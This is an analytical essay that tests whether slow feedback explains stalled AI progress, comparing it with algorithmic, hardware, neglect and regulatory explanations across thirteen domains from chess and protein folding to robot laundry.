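OpenAI divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. Researchers get feedback on these activities in very different ways. The waiting times below are rough and assume that researchers have the computing power they need.

| Part of the research | What shows whether it worked | Typical wait |
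|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Error messages and tests | Seconds to minutes |
| Making a program faster | A timed run | Minutes to hours |
| Trying an idea on a small model | The model's test scores | Hours to days |
| Finding out whether the idea helps a large model | A full-size training run | Weeks to months |
| Choosing a research direction | Whether the resulting work proves useful | Months to years |

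As coding gets faster, the slower parts of a project increasingly limit its pace. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of programming, three weeks of waiting for experiments and two weeks of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents make the programming five times as fast, the project still takes six weeks. If they reduce the programming time to zero, it takes five. OpenAI makes the same general point and adds that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

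Its figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. According to iXBT, agents' working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, about an elevenfold increase in five months. On an internal version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Some of the benefit may not have appeared yet, because work that agents did in October would affect only later models.

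Agents made few of the decisions. In September, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training attributed all of its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

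Feedback is also slow for people learning to choose research directions, and they see far fewer examples than a language model does. They manage partly by learning from colleagues who have already seen many projects succeed or fail. A model might similarly learn from written records of past research, without waiting for the outcome of every new project. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

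## Other explanations researchers give

OpenAI's agents did worst on some tasks that a program can easily check, so slow feedback can't be the only thing holding AI back. Researchers have proposed other causes, mostly in debates about robotics. Several of them run companies that would benefit if people accepted their explanations.

### Learning algorithms

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". Patel argues that people need very little training to do useful work by teleoperating today's robots, so the hardware must be good enough, and a good learner must need only a little experience with it. If a robot needs recordings from a thousand homes to learn the same work, it lacks a person's ability to learn.

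Patel extends the argument beyond robots. At a dinner, a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a network could easily learn this. But Patel points out that building a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides wouldn't be worth the effort, and the next small task would need another pipeline. On this view, AI can fall behind people even in a job made up of tasks that an expert can check at a glance.

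Researchers usually reply that people don't learn from scratch. In Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, notes that a 16-year-old learning to drive has already spent years learning about the world. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg observes that people can clear a dinner table using only one eye, apparently because they already understand how objects behave.

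This reply is weaker than it looks if we count experience in hours. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours of experience, and Generalist has recorded more than five times as much. But a child practises with its own hands and feels what happens, whereas the recordings show other people's movements. Evolution may also have given the child a head start.

Patel's account and the data account may also describe the same fact. A developer is short of data when

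examples the algorithm needs > examples the developer can get

A better algorithm reduces the number of attempts a system needs, and faster or cheaper feedback increases the number it can make. If a robot needs 2,000 attempts to learn to fold a towel and a person needs five, it is equally true that the robot hasn't practiced enough and that it learns too little from each attempt.

Physical Intelligence doesn't treat the quantity of data as the whole problem either. When Patel asked why the company didn't collect a hundred times as much data, Levine said it still had to work out which data and training methods would make robots faster and more robust.

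The best evidence for Patel's account would be a new algorithm that learned unfamiliar physical tasks as quickly as people do, using only the data that existing systems have. Generalist's model learns from one demonstration, but it doesn't qualify because the company changed its data, computing and algorithms together.

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that AI could learn new jobs faster than people do even if it needs 1,000 times as much data as a person, because tens of thousands of copies could collect the data and pool it. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

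### Engineering before data

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. But the best data would come from such robots at work, and they don't exist yet.

Goldberg proposes starting with "good old-fashioned engineering." Engineers divide a task into modules based on geometry and physics, which they can test and replace separately. One module might locate a package, another calculate the joint angles needed to reach it, and a third correct the motors as the arm moves. Combined with learned components, these modules can make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then collects data as it works, which its maker uses to teach it related skills. Ambi's machines, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg also cites the robotaxi company Waymo, though he has only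 heard secondhand that it combines the two approaches.

Goldberg agrees that robots lack data and disagrees with the data enthusiasts mainly about how to get it. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded two robotics companies, Ambi and Jacobi.

Others think progress has been slow because developers divided the task into separate modules. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says that the connections between modules broke down even when developers trained each module on data. A person picking up a glass doesn't first calculate its position and then plan a path to it. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a writer who used to favor planning and modular methods now expects data to solve robotics "eventually", with modules that developers train together.

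Engineers could test Goldberg's view by adding classical modules to a learned policy without collecting new data. If the robot then handled unfamiliar objects almost as well as a person, a lack of classical engineering would explain its earlier failures better than slow feedback would.

### The *Science Robotics* debate

Goldberg moderated a debate on this question at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, published in *Science Robotics*. The table draws on MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* and on notes by Grassmann (2025), *Will Data Solve Robotics?* "Models" here means mathematical descriptions of robots and their surroundings.

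| Speaker | Side | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Rus, MIT | Data | Physics works in controlled settings but can't fully describe tasks like folding laundry |
| Russ Tedrake, MIT | Data | With more demonstrations, robots began to recover from mistakes without special programming |
| Animesh Garg, Georgia Tech | Data | Complex tasks need a lot of experimental work before anyone can model them |
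| Leslie Kaelbling, MIT | Models | Without models, a system may work until it suddenly doesn't |
| Aude Billard, EPFL | Models | Real data is scarce, and only data that contains something new helps |
| Frank Park, Seoul National University | Models | Large learned systems are expensive, and their rare failures can be catastrophic |

Both sides accept that robots need data but disagree about whether data is enough. Praxis Currents' *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an addendum to the debate, argues for data but leaves that question open. It also warns that a wrong model can rule out the best solution. The two positions overlap. Grassmann notes that simulated data comes from a model, so a robot that learns in simulation also relies on engineering.

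Each speaker had to defend an assigned side, so the even split doesn't mean that roboticists are evenly divided. Grassmann says that all six speakers respect hybrid approaches.

A vote at a conference in China gives a better idea of what roboticists expect. According to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, about 80% of some 3,000 attendees rejected the claim that humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. After a debate, 90% rejected it. Goldberg thinks the change came from an argument that earlier inventions hadn't raised unemployment, so the vote partly measured opinions about jobs. The vote also didn't cover what was holding robots back.

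Experts also disagree about dates. In 2025, Levine's median estimate was five years until robots could run a household on their own. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that robot butlers wouldn't arrive within ten years. Each forecast suits the forecaster's business, since Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, is trying to build general-purpose robot models and Goldberg's, Ambi, sells machines for particular tasks.

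### Hands and touch

Patel's argument depends on people being able to do the work through today's robots. For some tasks they probably can't, because the robots lack the necessary hands and sense of touch. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes two videos of a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds normally and about four times as long with numbed fingertips. The videos show only one person, and she did eventually light the match, but she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and years of practice.

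Brooks's main argument is that AI systems lack data about touch. Engineers could record and replay speech, images and text long before AI systems learned from them, but no comparable technology exists for touch. Companies that train robots on video therefore leave out information that dexterity depends on. This argument overlaps with the slow-feedback hypothesis, because a missing sensor makes a class of training examples unavailable. Some researchers are trying to collect such examples. One MIT group attaches a robot hand to a glove, so that the wearer controls the robot's fingers while sensors on those fingers record touch.

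Robot hands are also a problem. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most robots use suction cups or a gripper with two parallel fingers.

Physical Intelligence's researchers reply that robots don't yet make full use of even these simple grippers. Hausman says that teleoperated robots could clean a whole house more than a decade ago, and Levine says that today's AI is "not pushing the hardware to the limit". A robot with ordinary grippers folded towels 250 times without a failure, which supports their view. But Brooks quotes his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels needs little force or precision. Hardware is a more plausible obstacle for striking a match or fastening a button.

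Here too, people on both sides have commercial interests. Physical Intelligence develops models meant to control any robot, so it gains if investors think intelligence is the bottleneck. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked why it isn't building humanoids.

Better hardware can also speed up learning by making practice cheaper. Levine paid $30,000 for each robot arm when he started his laboratory at Berkeley, and Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000. But Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks the price of machines that do real lifting might fall fourfold at most. Both figures could be right, because a light research arm is a different product from a humanoid that carries heavy loads. *It Can Think* credits much of the recent growth in robot data to two inexpensive designs, the ALOHA teleoperation system and the hand-held UMI gripper.

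Teleoperation can help show whether a robot fails at a task because of its hardware or because its policy has had too little feedback from practice. If skilled operators can't button a shirt through a robot, even when they can feel everything its sensors detect, more practice probably wouldn't enable a policy to do it with that robot either.

### Money and attention

AI labs may progress slowly in some domains because they hardly work on them. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says AI companies have spent billions of dollars on experts to write questions and example answers. If they had spent as much on neglected domains, AI might have improved quickly in those too.

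Levine makes a similar case for robots. He says industrial laboratories used to treat robot learning as basic research, but a general robot model needs an effort "more like the Apollo program". His company is attempting such an effort, so he has an interest in making this argument.

Neglect does not convincingly explain slow progress in robot manipulation as a whole. Brooks traces the work back to a computer-controlled hand that stacked blocks in 1961, and researchers have continued it since. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. Much of this money is recent, though, so its full effect may not be visible yet.

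Neglect is a more plausible explanation for a task like translating Tlingit, which few companies have a financial reason to work on. But a domain that nobody has seriously tried to improve isn't stalled in the sense used here, which requires sustained effort. Slow feedback can also contribute to neglect, for example when a laboratory avoids a problem because every experiment takes two years.

It would be easier to tell whether neglect or slow feedback causes a lag in a domain where results can be scored quickly and for little money. If AI lagged far behind people there for years and then caught up soon after a laboratory started spending money on it, the lag would be explained by neglect rather than slow feedback.

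### Reliability and regulation

A skilled AI system can still go unused. Hausman says that some tasks aren't suitable for robots yet because a failure could be catastrophic, and that homes raise privacy and safety concerns. Waymo's cars call on remote human operators in unfamiliar situations. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, which is probably less than 1% of the packages they handle. A warehouse can tolerate that, but a hospital couldn't accept a similar rate of serious surgical errors. Regulators may cause further delay by requiring proof of safety first.

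Patel dismisses the idea that slow adoption explains AI's limited economic effect, calling it "cope". Patel argues that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell in advance who will be good at the job. If AI were as capable as those people, companies would adopt it very quickly. This argument is strong for office work but weaker for medicine or driving, where a capable system may still need legal permission.

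Reliability is also part of skill. If a household robot handles 200 objects a day and has a 1% chance of dropping each one, it will drop two a day on average and drop nothing on only about 13% of days (0.99²⁰⁰). We would call a person with that record clumsy, so the owner's reluctance to use the robot would reflect a real lack of skill.

A demand for reliability can slow down learning as well as adoption, because rare failures take many attempts to detect. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At the towel-folding robot's pace of 47 seconds per attempt, that would take one robot about 16 days of continuous work. If the robot fails and the developer changes its policy, the count starts again.

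Regulation would be the better explanation if a medical system matched the best specialists in a fair test that included rare cases, and hospitals used it in one country while the law prohibited it in another.

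## Testing the explanation across domains

Weak algorithms, poor hardware, neglect and slow feedback can each explain why AI lags in one domain. Comparing many domains is a better test, because a general cause of stalls should be common in the domains that stalled and rare in the others.

### Thirteen domains compared

The table rates five possible causes in each domain and then gives the outcome. The ratings follow these rules:

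- Cost is the price of one more scored attempt or labelled example, whoever pays it. Low is under $1, medium is $1 to $100, and high is anything above that.
- Delay is the clock time between an action and its score, with games running at computer speed.
- A simulator is exact if the task itself takes place in software, and unnecessary if one answer doesn't change the next situation. "Good" and "poor" are judgements.
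- An automatic check exists if a program can score a new attempt without a person or a laboratory.
- The stock of examples is large if at least 100,000 digital records exist of people doing the task, or of whatever the system has to predict.

The outcome is the time AI took to go from amateur level to above the best people, or the nearest available measure.

| Domain | Cost | Delay | Simulator | Automatic check | Stock of examples | Outcome |
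|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Low | Seconds | Exact | Yes | Large | 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Low | Seconds | Exact | Yes | Large | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Low | Minutes | Exact | Yes | Large | About 21 years to strong professional level (1998–2018) |
| NetHack | Low | Seconds | Exact | Yes | Large | Still below |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Low | Seconds | Unnecessary | Yes | Small | About five years to a score of 88% (2019–2024) |
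| Contest mathematics | Low to medium | Minutes | Unnecessary | Yes, with an answer key | Large | Roughly three years to olympiad gold-medal level (2022–2025) |
| Naming everyday images | Low | Seconds | Unnecessary | No | Large | 3 years from untrained to trained human level |
| Grading retinopathy photographs | Medium | Hours to days | Unnecessary | No | Small, then large from 2015 | 20 years from just below expert level to expert level (1996–2016) |
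| Translation between major languages | Medium | Minutes | Unnecessary | Rough | Large | Close to professionals, but disputed |
| Protein structure | High | Months | Poor | Only for solved proteins | Large | 26 years to rival many laboratory measurements (1994–2020) |
| Ten-day weather forecasts | High | Up to ten days | Good | Yes | Large | About five years to beat a leading physics-based forecast (2018–2023) |
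| Drone racing | Low | Seconds | Good | Yes | Small | Six years to champion level (2016–2022) |
| Folding household laundry | Medium | About a minute | Poor | No | Small | Still below |

Fast feedback predicts these outcomes poorly. Chess, Go, StarCraft and NetHack have favorable ratings in every column, yet AI took decades to master chess and Go and still plays NetHack far worse than experts. Laundry has mostly unfavorable ratings, as the hypothesis predicts, but examples for protein structure prediction cost more and take longer to obtain than examples for laundry. The clearest advantage of protein structure prediction over laundry is its large stock of examples.

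The outcome dates are uncertain. The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which counts from 1957 until a program's rating passed the highest human rating. Counting until Deep Blue's 1997 match against world champion Garry Kasparov would give 40 years. For StarCraft, Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) uses the date of DeepMind's 2018 victory over one strong professional. A year later, the program beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). Neither result shows that it surpassed the best players. The comparison with people also depends on how quickly the rules let the program issue commands.

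Johnson says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that AI took about ten years to reach expert level, but the first and last programs listed there are 20 years apart. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an earlier attempt at such timings, found that some programs had been compared only with experts, so nobody knows when they passed amateurs.

The number of years a domain seems to take also depends on the start date chosen. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another three to match a trained one. Counting from an earlier date would make progress in image classification look much slower, even though the feedback available in the domain would be the same.

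### METR's cross-domain study

Time horizons measure progress in different domains in the same unit. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated these horizons from existing results.

In contest mathematics, science questions and software, models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent clicks through websites or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving system improved by about one doubling every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

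When METR had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks, it fitted the same kind of curve as in its software study. Some leaderboards give only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For these, METR assumed the average steepness from its own software tasks, on which doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

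Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person 10 minutes and the other half take 160 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 40 minutes, however steep the curve is. But a score of 80% implies a horizon of about 5 hours at the steepness METR assumes, 3.4 hours if the curve is twice as steep, and 21 hours if it is half as steep. METR warns that its estimates can be very inaccurate when a horizon is far from a benchmark's typical task length.

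Estimates of how long the tasks take humans were also rough for many benchmarks. One METR researcher timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and used his memory of interview practice to estimate times for programming problems. METR left video questions out of its main comparison because longer videos weren't much harder for models.

For Tesla, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. It converted distances from a website that tracks disengagements into times, assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a car fails at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, it has an even chance of lasting

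k × ln 2 minutes

so one disengagement every 100 minutes gives a horizon of 69 minutes. Drivers may have used the system only where they expected it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's product, not the best self-driving technology.

Progress was slowest in self-driving, the only physical domain with a reported trend, which fits the hypothesis. But Tesla has a large fleet, and a driver's intervention provides immediate feedback, so scarce or late feedback doesn't obviously explain the difference. Feedback may also become scarcer as the car improves. If a car goes from failing once every 10 hours to once every 100, then 1,000 hours of driving provide about 10 failures to learn from instead of 100. The car also has to make decisions in real time on its own computer, whereas language models have improved partly by spending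 longer on each answer.

Computer use shows that a domain can be far behind without progressing slowly. METR describes it as about two years behind the other digital domains, enough time for a horizon that doubles every four months to grow 64-fold. In a sample of failures on the OSWorld benchmark, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor tools are therefore a plausible reason for the lag, although METR notes that they may not explain similar results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying text.

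METR doesn't appear to have updated the full comparison; in September 2026, its page of software results still referred readers to the 2025 study for other domains. *OSWorld 2.0 (2026)* suggests that software trends carry over only partly to computer use. Agents struggled with 76% of the tasks that were hard for people, but also with 44% of the easy ones, because of what they had to see and click. *BRIDGE (2026)* estimated how long tasks take people from models' results instead of timing people. Across its benchmarks, it put the leading models' time horizons at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

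### Fast feedback without fast progress

Go programmers had fast feedback for decades before they had a method that could make good use of it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs beat human beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Computers could always play a complete game and determine the winner, but for most of this period programmers relied heavily on handwritten rules. They lacked the computing power and neural networks that would let a program learn enough from millions of games.

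Chess programs passed the best people about a decade before Go programs did, with much less learning. They searched enormous numbers of move sequences and judged the resulting positions largely by formulas that people had written. They learned relatively little from self-play, so its quick results can't be the main reason they succeeded. The size of the search mattered more, and Go has far more possible moves to search.

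ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, also had fast feedback. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program can check an answer instantly, but OpenAI's GPT-4o still solved only about 5% of the puzzles in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 reached 88%. Toner notes that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and that OpenAI didn't disclose how it chose which answer to submit. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since verified scores above 97%.

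Answers were easy to check, but developers didn't have enough varied examples. Chollet published only 800 puzzles and designed the hidden ones to require new rules, so practice on the published set had limited value. Neglect may also have slowed progress, since a prize of more than $1 million drew many more teams to the problem in 2024.

NetHack is a better example because AI is still far behind. In this 1987 dungeon game, players explore a new maze each time, and death is permanent. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* notes that people can take years to master it without guides. Winning requires descending more than 50 levels, which often takes tens of thousands of actions.

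Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave language models a searchable log of everything that had happened in the game. They measured how far an agent got by its deepest dungeon level and highest experience level, and its score was the share of human games reaching that point that were eventually won. The best single run scored 25.7%, and the previous published best was 20.6%. In another test, an agent played five games in the same dungeon and reached 40.8%. It scored higher partly because it already knew the dungeon, so that score isn't comparable with one from an unfamiliar dungeon. A weak character can sometimes raise its score by rushing down to a dangerous level, so a score of 25.7% doesn't mean the agent would win a quarter of its games.

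NetHack gives feedback quickly in clock time, but thousands of actions may separate an early mistake from the character's death. It therefore fits the hypothesis if delay is measured in steps. However, AlphaZero learned to play Go well despite a delay of around 200 moves, and there is no agreed number of steps at which feedback counts as slow.

Some systems also fail to use the feedback they get. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* tested three models from 2026 on a card game in which an expert scores 20 out of 21. The models scored far lower and didn't improve over 30 playthroughs. Recent models start with somewhat higher scores than older ones, but Epoch AI found no sign that they learn better as they play. Part of the problem may be memory, since on NetHack a coding agent with a log scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same agent without one.

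### Slow feedback without a stall

Machine translation improved without a reliable automatic check. The usual scoring programs measured how closely an attempt matched a translation that a person had written, so a good translation in different words could score badly. Developers made progress anyway because parliaments, companies and publishers had already produced huge numbers of texts in two languages.

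Google Translate began switching to neural networks in 2016, and Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. Other researchers then found that professional translators preferred the human versions when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. So the archive of existing translations was enough for rapid progress, but it isn't clear that AI has passed the best translators.

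AI does much better with French than with Tlingit, which has very little text. A program can't reliably check translations into either language, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. The amount of text can, though neglect of Tlingit may also play a part.

Protein structure is a stronger test because each new example takes so much laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict that shape from the chain. Since 1971, laboratories have deposited the structures they determine in a free archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of them, which would represent 85,000 years of work if each took one scientist six months.

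Every two years since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP have predicted protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was about 92 out of 100, and the organizers considered a score of 90 roughly comparable to results from laboratory methods. The system still did worse on proteins with few known relatives, which fits the idea that its success depended on the archive.

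The archive provided fast feedback as well as examples. Developers could hide a known structure from the system, ask for a prediction and have a program calculate the error immediately. A measurement that had taken months could be reused to train and test any number of systems. This is consistent with much of Wei's law, since the predictions had become easy to verify. However, the table's ratings for the cost and delay of a new example can be misleading when developers already have many old ones.

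Weather forecasters had both a large archive and a good simulator. The European weather centre, ECMWF, simulates the atmosphere by solving equations on supercomputers, and has reconstructed decades of weather by combining such a model with past observations. DeepMind's GraphCast trained on 39 years of this record, or about 57,000 six-hour steps, to predict the weather six hours ahead. It produces a ten-day forecast by repeating this prediction. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

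Since 2025, ECMWF has run its own learned weather model alongside its physics-based one. The learned model still depends on a physics-based system, which helped produce the training record and supplies the starting conditions for new forecasts. The developers could score each training attempt against past weather instead of waiting ten days to see what happened.

The same 39-year archive contains only 39 winters from which to learn to predict whether the next one will be unusually cold. The instruments and the laws of physics are the same as for daily forecasts, so a learned model that was good at daily forecasts but poor at seasonal ones would be evidence that the number of examples matters. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the atmosphere is also harder to predict further ahead.

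### Biases in the comparison

This comparison has the same bias as Wei's evidence, because it mostly covers domains that researchers could easily score. METR adds that researchers may choose domains where they expect progress within months. METR's benchmarks cover few of the skills that matter in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Other broad comparisons have similar limits. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found consistent progress on every dimension it could observe, but its tests used only text and didn't involve agents. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* estimates that models passed the average person in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025, but the estimate covers only technical and scientific benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up in 2024, but says this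 may not apply to tasks that are harder to verify.

Having few slow-feedback domains to compare makes any effect of feedback speed harder to detect, but it doesn't necessarily bias the result. Developers' choices about where to spend money are more likely to exaggerate the effect. Suppose feedback speed made no difference, but ten times as much spending doubled the pace of progress. If laboratories spent ten times as much on domains with fast feedback, those domains would progress twice as fast, and the feedback would appear to be the reason.

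Famous successes bias the comparison in the opposite direction. People mention protein structure and weather because the archives of data turned out to be enough. Seismologists have recorded millions of earthquakes, and a program could check predictions automatically, yet nobody can reliably predict the time, place and size of the next large one. Such prediction may be impossible, and no human expert can do it either, so this failure isn't a stall in AI progress. But leaving out such cases makes archives look more useful than they are.

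The sample is also small. Five yes-or-no causes can combine in 32 ways, and 13 domains can cover at most 13 of those, so many rules would fit the table equally well. The domains aren't independent, either. DeepMind built the leading systems for Go, StarCraft and protein structure, as well as the weather model GraphCast, so part of what these domains have in common could be the skill and budget of one laboratory.

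The biggest weakness is probably hindsight. Anyone who rates the domains already knows which ones succeeded, and several ratings could reasonably change.

| Case | Rating that counts against the hypothesis | Rating that saves it |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Quick feedback, because games run fast | Slow feedback, because the outcome depends on thousands of actions |
| ARC-AGI-1 before 2024 | Quick feedback, because a program checks each answer | Scarce feedback, because few puzzles existed |
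| Protein structure | Slow feedback, because laboratories need months | Quick feedback, because the answers were already in an archive |

Researchers could reduce this bias by having one group rate domains from descriptions alone while another dates the outcomes. They could also rate domains where AI is still below human level and check in five years which ones it has mastered.

### Feedback or the best available signal

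Even a large archive doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of information. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Coding is an exception among jobs because the available text is the work itself. For most other jobs, people have written advice and commentary but haven't recorded the steps they took. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

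The distinction is useful, though Reed argues for it informally and admits to making "bombastic claims". Translation archives contain completed translations and the Protein Data Bank contains solved structures, but a library of management books mostly describes management, so its size is weak evidence that a model trained on it could run a company.

The quality of the best source of signal that existing methods can use may predict AI progress in a domain better than feedback alone. Signal here means any information that helps a system improve, whether it comes from practice, a suitable archive or skills learned on other tasks. A domain may need only one good source.

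| Domain | Best source of signal | Method that used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Experts' knowledge | Handwritten formulas and fast search | Above the best people by 2006 |
| Go | Self-play | Neural networks and search | Above the best people by 2017 |
| Protein structure | Solved structures | Neural networks | Close to laboratory accuracy for many proteins in 2020 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Skills from other problems and a few hundred puzzles | Reasoning models | 88% in 2024 |
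| NetHack | Unlimited play and many recorded human games | None has been good enough | Still below |
| Laundry | Demonstrations and slow practice | Imitation, then practice | Reliable on some familiar items |

This account fits more cases than feedback speed does, but we can also easily explain away its failures. If AI does badly despite plenty of signal, we can always say that no existing method could use that signal. The account becomes testable only if we list the methods in advance.

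Someone in 2017 who knew that neural networks could learn from self-play and large archives would probably have predicted success in StarCraft, protein structure, weather forecasting and NetHack. Three of those predictions would have been roughly right, but the one about NetHack would still be wrong nine years later. Someone who looked only at how much new examples cost and how long they take to get would have predicted success in StarCraft and NetHack and stalls in the other two, and would have been right only about StarCraft. These four cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since we chose them knowing the results.

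Skills that carry over from other tasks are the hardest source of progress to rate in advance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's tests of general-purpose models on a four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks in August 2025. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes. Clark attributes the improvement to scaling up the general models. If so, a domain can progress with little practice or data of its own, and nobody could have predicted that from a table of feedback speeds.

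Household robots could help show which of the two predictors matters more. Practice on real objects is still slow, but companies have recorded more than a million hours of people using their hands. If robots soon do laundry as well as people, mainly by learning from these recordings, the archive will have mattered more than the speed of practice. If the archives grow tenfold and robots still can't handle unfamiliar clothes, either the recordings lack something important, such as touch, or robots need much more practice of their own.
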